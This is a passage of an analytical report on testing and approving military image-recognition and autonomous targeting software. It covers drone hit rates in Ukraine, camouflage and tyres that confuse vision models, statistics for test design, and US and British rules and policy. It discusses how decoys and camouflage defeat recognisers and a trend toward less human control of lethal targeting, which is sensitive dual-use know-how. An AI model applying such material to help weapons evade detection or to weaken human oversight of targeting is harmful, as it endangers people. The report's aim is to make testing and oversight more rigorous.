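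Matviyuk reported less success, telling Military Times that automatic targeting could capture less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. This may be consistent with Bondar's figures, which only cover drones that already have something to aim at. If software can lock on to 45% of targets and hits 75% of those, it hits about a third of all targets. A pilot can sometimes attack camouflaged targets by aiming at a suspicious mound of branches or the end of a set of tracks, where the software detects nothing it was trained to recognise.

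Fog, snow and darkness make failures more likely, as does thermal crossover for drones with thermal cameras. Videos of successful attacks do not show how often these failures happen, since neither side has much reason to publish its misses.

#### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, gave another explanation, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

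The effect is plausible, because a network that has learned the long, clean edges of a wing may respond weakly when dozens of dark circles interrupt them. It should also be temporary, because developers can add pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to their training images, and a covered bomber still has a bomber's length, shape and parking place. Moore's remark shows that the US military took the problem seriously, but not how many aircraft the tyres would hide.

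In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and hit a number of bombers, some of which had tyres on them. Pilots controlled the drones over mobile phone networks, and the service said that software trained on old Soviet bombers in a museum could take over if the signal failed. This attack was not a clear test of whether tyres confuse such software either, because a pilot who knows what a bomber looks like will recognise it despite the tyres.

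#### Choosing a target without a pilot

Some drones are designed to find targets for themselves. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described one, the Russian V2U, which carried an Nvidia computing module and could reportedly search for and select targets on its own. The hardware shows that the Russians were attempting autonomous targeting, but not how often the drone selects the right target.

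American experience suggests that this is difficult. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on US drones. Engineers adapted Maven's models to run on them, but the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many different aircraft and boats, and some companies preferred their own. The United States tried early versions of two such weapons in the Ukraine war, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash.

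Some American planners think that less accurate software would be acceptable at sea because, in a war with China, the United States could warn civilian ships to leave an area and then treat everything in it as hostile. This would improve precision without improving the software. Suppose an area contains 30 enemy warships and 120 civilian vessels, and the drones can detect ships but not tell them apart. Only 20% of their detections would be warships. If 110 of the civilian vessels left, 75% would be warships, but the rest would still be civilian vessels. The drones also could not recognise an American ship that entered the area.

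## Testing and approving image recognition for military use

Before armed forces rely on image recognition, they need to know how often it will fail where they plan to use it. They can't learn this from most published scores, because the test images resembled the training images too closely or included no empty ground. Better tests are possible but expensive.

### Keeping the test separate

Developers often shuffle their images and set some aside at random for testing. With video, almost every test frame then has a close match in the training set, because one minute of footage of a parked tank contains 1,800 nearly identical frames. A tester should instead hold back whole sites and dates, so that the ground, the individual vehicles and the day's weather are new to the software.

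Using the same test repeatedly also makes its results less reliable. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a true detection rate of 80%, and the developer keeps whichever scores best on 100 test images. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chosen version will typically score about 87%, although it is no better than the others.

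For this reason, someone other than the builder should keep the final test images, accept one fixed version of the software and run it once. Independent testers also have less reason to choose pictures that suit the product, as the 1966 contractor suspected companies did.

The tester should report results for each condition separately, as evaluators did with MSTAR's extended tests. If 90% of the test vehicles stand on dry ground and 10% stand in snow, software that finds 95% of the vehicles on dry ground but only 30% of those in snow still has an overall detection rate of 88.5%.

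### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to show that a recogniser fails on fewer than 5% of T-72s standing in the open on snow-covered farmland. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent trials without a failure would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A run of 59 successes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in this condition is below 5%. For any failure rate p, the number of trials without a failure is

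n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

Testing is expensive because each combination of conditions needs its own set of tests. Ten vehicle types, three kinds of terrain, three ground states (dry, wet and snow-covered) and two levels of concealment make 180 combinations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials in one condition | In 30 conditions | In all 180 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,770 | 10,620 |
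| 1% | 299 | 8,970 | 53,820 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 89,850 | 539,100 |

A tester can cover every pair of circumstances, such as a T-72 with snow or snow with forest, with 30 well-chosen combinations. This saves five-sixths of the work but may miss a failure that occurs only when three circumstances combine, such as a T-72 in a snowy forest.

Even these numbers assume no failures. If the recogniser fails once, the tester needs 93 trials in that condition to support the same claim, and 124 if it fails twice. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. But if the true rate were 5% in all 180 conditions, about nine of them would still show no failures by chance.

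Trials are independent only if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. SAIP's 1,528 test images appear to have shown just six vehicles. If results for images of the same vehicle had a correlation of only 0.1, the images would provide about as much information as 58 independent trials.

To measure the false alarm rate, the tester needs a large enough area of ground rather than a large enough number of vehicles. If a search of A square kilometres produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3 / A per square kilometre with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per square kilometre therefore requires searching at least 30 square kilometres of each kind of ground in each relevant season.

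### Checking the confidence scores

To measure calibration, testers group detections by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct. About 140 independent detections marked "90%" are enough to estimate their true accuracy to within roughly 5 points.

Testers also have to check calibration separately for each condition. Suppose a system marks every detection "80%" and is right 95% of the time in desert and 65% of the time in snow. With equal numbers of detections in desert and snow, it would appear perfectly calibrated overall.

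### Warnings about unfamiliar images

Since no test can cover everything, a recogniser should also warn users when an image is unlike its training data. The simplest check compares the image's sensor, viewing angle, region and season with a list of those in the training set. This check could have flagged the overhead views in the Air Force's missile test.

Other methods examine the image itself. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and an average texture score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. For a new image with brightness b and texture t, the software can calculate

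distance² = ((b − 10) / 2)² + ((t − 5) / 1)²

If the two measurements are unrelated and normally distributed, only about 5% of familiar images score above 6. A snow scene with brightness 18 and texture 7 scores 20, so the software issues a warning. In practice, developers use hundreds of measurements taken from inside the network and account for correlations between them.

A system that warns of unfamiliar images also makes errors. If it flags 5% of familiar images, 10,000 familiar images a day produce 500 false warnings, and an analyst could easily overlook 18 genuine warnings among them. A change of season is easier to notice, because the share of flagged images might jump from 5% to 60% in a day. The tester can measure how well the warnings work by leaving all snow images out of training and then counting how many of them the software flags.

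The recogniser can still misidentify an image that the warning software doesn't flag. A good decoy is designed to look familiar, and the software can't detect a difference that it doesn't measure.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the software is in use, somebody has to keep measuring its errors. To estimate how many targets it misses, analysts have to search a random sample of the images in which it reported nothing. If one in 1,000 of these images contains a tank, finding 50 tanks means searching about 50,000 images, or more than 400 hours at 30 seconds each. A unit can save time by parking its own vehicles at known positions and checking whether the software finds them, but this does not test how well it finds vehicles under the enemy's camouflage.

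When performance drops, developers can retrain the model on new images. The tester then has to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, because retraining can make a network worse at something it did well before. In Shaya's experiments, adding steep-angle radar images of some vehicles to the training data made the network worse at recognizing others.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

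The main American rule on testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

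Both kinds must undergo realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Once a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

These duties cover much of what a good test needs, but the directive does not specify a number of trials, a maximum failure rate or a list of conditions, so two programmes could both comply after very different amounts of testing. The directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

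Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A move from desert to jungle could qualify, but the directive doesn't specify how large the change must be.

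The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover software that marks vehicles for an analyst, even if a commander later attacks one of them, but it would cover the same model built into a weapon's targeting equipment. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

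#### When does a group stop being a group?

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions leave unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one under the operator's original decision.

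How far the tanks may have moved affects how accurate the software has to be. Suppose a formation had ten tanks in one square kilometre, and the drones find 80% of tanks with 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. If the tanks stay put, about 99% of detections are tanks. If they drive at 30 km/h for 20 minutes, they could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of 314 square kilometres. Searching that area would produce about 31 false alarms, and only about 20% of detections would be tanks. Tests on intact formations would therefore not show that the software is accurate enough for the wider search.

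### The revision and the push for speed

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The 2023 text applies until the Pentagon replaces it.

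The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't intended for. MSTAR's standard test measured something close to reliability, and its extended tests came closer to measuring robustness. The memorandum requires both but doesn't set a level for either. The test methods go to two White House officials before publication, and agencies may classify the methods.

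In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. A commander can be accountable for a strike even without the test results needed to judge the software beforehand.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts most weight on speed. Pierson summarises its priorities as speed, integration into operations and accountable execution. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, was more cautious. He could imagine AI choosing targets,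 but said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

In April the Pentagon approved, but did not release, a revised targeting doctrine that points towards less human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the doctrine describes a future role for AI in starting actions while people monitor them. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

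Project Agincourt is Hegseth's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. In October its leaders promised to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat results can add to controlled tests, because combat supplies conditions that a test range lacks, but they can't replace those tests. After a strike, units often can't tell what they hit, as in Kosovo, and they rarely learn what the software missed.

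#### Do programmes follow the rules?

For a report of 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and include real-time monitoring. Officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not align with those principles. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

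Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. From 2023, the division that teaches the principles could hire ten people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

### Other testers and other countries

The Pentagon's independent test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must approve operational test plans for major weapons programmes and any others it oversees. It also sets standards for collecting data after systems are fielded. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46. Maven's best-known success rates come from Manson's reporting, not from this office.

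In 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a separate pilot programme that would use a common framework to accredit AI models for analysing images and maps. Accreditation could save each user from repeating the same tests. A user in the Philippines would still need to know whether those tests included images of jungle, and how the model scored on them.

Britain's rules cover more kinds of software than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936*, published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, so it also covers software that only helps analysts. It requires testing throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. Britain, unlike the United States, has also ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new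 weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but not to publish the result.

### Is the technology ready?

Pierson thinks the United States has plenty of oversight but too little working software. She wants software to search images first by default, with analysts scanning them by hand only when they can justify it. She also wants pilot projects to have a deadline by which they enter regular use or end.

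She blames the slow adoption on institutions. Classification rules keep developers from the images they need, and approval procedures freeze a model when it should keep learning. Analysts, whose careers depend on their personal judgment, worry about what their value will be if machines examine the images first. She also argues that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than people.

Her evidence includes Maven, the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the war in Ukraine, and Chinese and Israeli practice. She writes that China gains its advantage in the South China Sea from tracking ships continuously and does not need to classify every one perfectly. This is a good argument for software that directs attention. But she gives no detection or false alarm rates for these examples, and wide use does not show how often the software is wrong. She acknowledges that Israel's rapid adoption has also led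 to disputes over accountability and civilian harm.

Analysts may distrust the software in the wrong situations, even if they distrust it because they have seen it fail, as Maven did with its early false detections and again in snow. Those failures involved models from several years ago, and an analyst would be wrong to reject a good ship detector because a tank detector once failed. Agencies could check whether distrust is misplaced by comparing how often analysts reject correct detections in conditions where the software does well and in conditions where it does badly.

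Whether an agency should search with software first or by hand depends partly on how many of the images its staff can examine. In the 18th Airborne Corps' comparison, soldiers identified 84% of tanks and Maven about 60%. If those rates held in a real search, and analysts kept every correct detection, searching with Maven first would find more tanks only if the staff could otherwise examine less than 71% of the images. If Maven found only 30% of tanks, as in snow, and soldiers still found 84%, the limit would be 36%. An agency with far more images than its staff can examine could reasonably accept a mediocre detector, while one watching a few important sites might do better by hand.

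Trust matters most when software filters out images that analysts will then never see. O'Connor traces this use to Cain's 1963 plan and says it is valuable only if analysts can trust the software to tell them what to ignore. High precision cannot establish that trust, because it does not measure how many targets are in the discarded images. Pierson's proposal would make this filtering routine, so it needs evidence on missed targets, and her examples do not provide it.

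Pierson's own requirements for targeting answer much of the sceptics' criticism. She says agencies must validate models across sensors, conditions and time, and she wants shared test facilities with many difficult cases and images without targets. Such a facility could also ease the conflict between fast retraining and careful testing. Collecting 10,620 independent trials might take months, but once the images exist, testers can run a new model on them in hours. The testers would have to keep the images from developers, add new ones as vehicles and decoys change, and have access to the classified images that Pierson says developers often cannot get.
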